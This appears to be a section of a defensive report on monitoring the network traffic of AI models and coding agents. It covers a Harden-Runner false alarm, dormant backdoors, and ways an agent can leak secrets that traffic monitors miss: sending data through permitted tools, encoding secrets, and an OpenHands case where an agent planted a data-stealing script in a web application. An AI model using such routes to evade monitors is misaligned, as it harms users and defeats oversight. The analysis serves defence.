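Network monitoring can raise false alarms that take work to investigate. On 28 April 2025, Harden-Runner began to flag a new GitHub address in several customers' builds at once. *Harden-Runner Detects New Traffic* (Akhigbe, 2025) reports that StepSecurity's engineers linked the alerts within minutes and suspected a change at GitHub, but had to ask GitHub's support staff to be sure. GitHub had started to deliver software releases from a new address. StepSecurity then updated its baseline and told customers with strict allow-lists to add the address.

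That harmless change looked much like the attack six weeks earlier, because in both cases a build contacted an unfamiliar GitHub address. An allowlist of every GitHub address would have avoided the false alarm but also let the attacker's code through. StepSecurity could compare traffic from many customers, but a company with one model server would have had to investigate alone.

Blocked connections need the same attention. StepSecurity advises updating the allow-list if the connection was harmless and replacing every secret the machine could reach if it was malicious. Users can hide alerts they consider false, but deciding which ones are false takes staff time. The alerts page is available only on StepSecurity's paid enterprise plan.

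Most of this evidence comes from companies that sell monitoring. They have good reason to publish their successes, and one detected attack does not show how many others a monitor missed. There seem to be no published detection or false-alarm rates for monitoring the traffic of open-weight models. The closest figures are for ModelShield and RE-MOAT, which monitor system calls instead.

### Harm that leaves no trace in the log

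A backdoor produces no traffic while it is dormant, so a month without suspicious connections might only mean that nobody had used the trigger. A model can also give a false answer without making any outside connection. That answer reaches the user over the same channel as a true one, so no network rule can separate the two.

An agent can also send stolen data through tools it is allowed to use, for example by putting a password in an email or in a comment on a code host. The connection goes to a permitted site, with a permitted method, from the user's account. Anthropic advises users to make sure an agent with broad credentials for an allowed site can't use them to leak data. A decrypting proxy could search the traffic for known secrets, but hostile code can encode a secret before sending it, as the November payload did.

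The monitor's location also matters. A monitor on the agent's machine could have recorded the script download in the timdedid models' command. The trojan that ThreatRoundup also describes was already inside the Mir2k files, so starting it required no download. If the command ran on an employee's laptop, monitoring the model server would not have helped in either case.

The OpenHands demonstration is the hardest case. The coding agent only had to write a line of text to a file, which added a script to a web application. The theft took place later, in the browsers of people who opened the application. Those browsers contacted the attacker's server over networks the developer does not control. A complete record of the developer's outgoing traffic from the agent's session could therefore contain no sign of the attack.

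The developer could still catch this by opening the finished application in a sandboxed browser and checking which servers it contacts. Websites can also give browsers an allow-list of servers from which scripts may load. The developer should write that list without the agent's help. Neither measure would reveal an ordinary security flaw that a malicious model had written into the code, because the flaw makes no connection until somebody exploits it.
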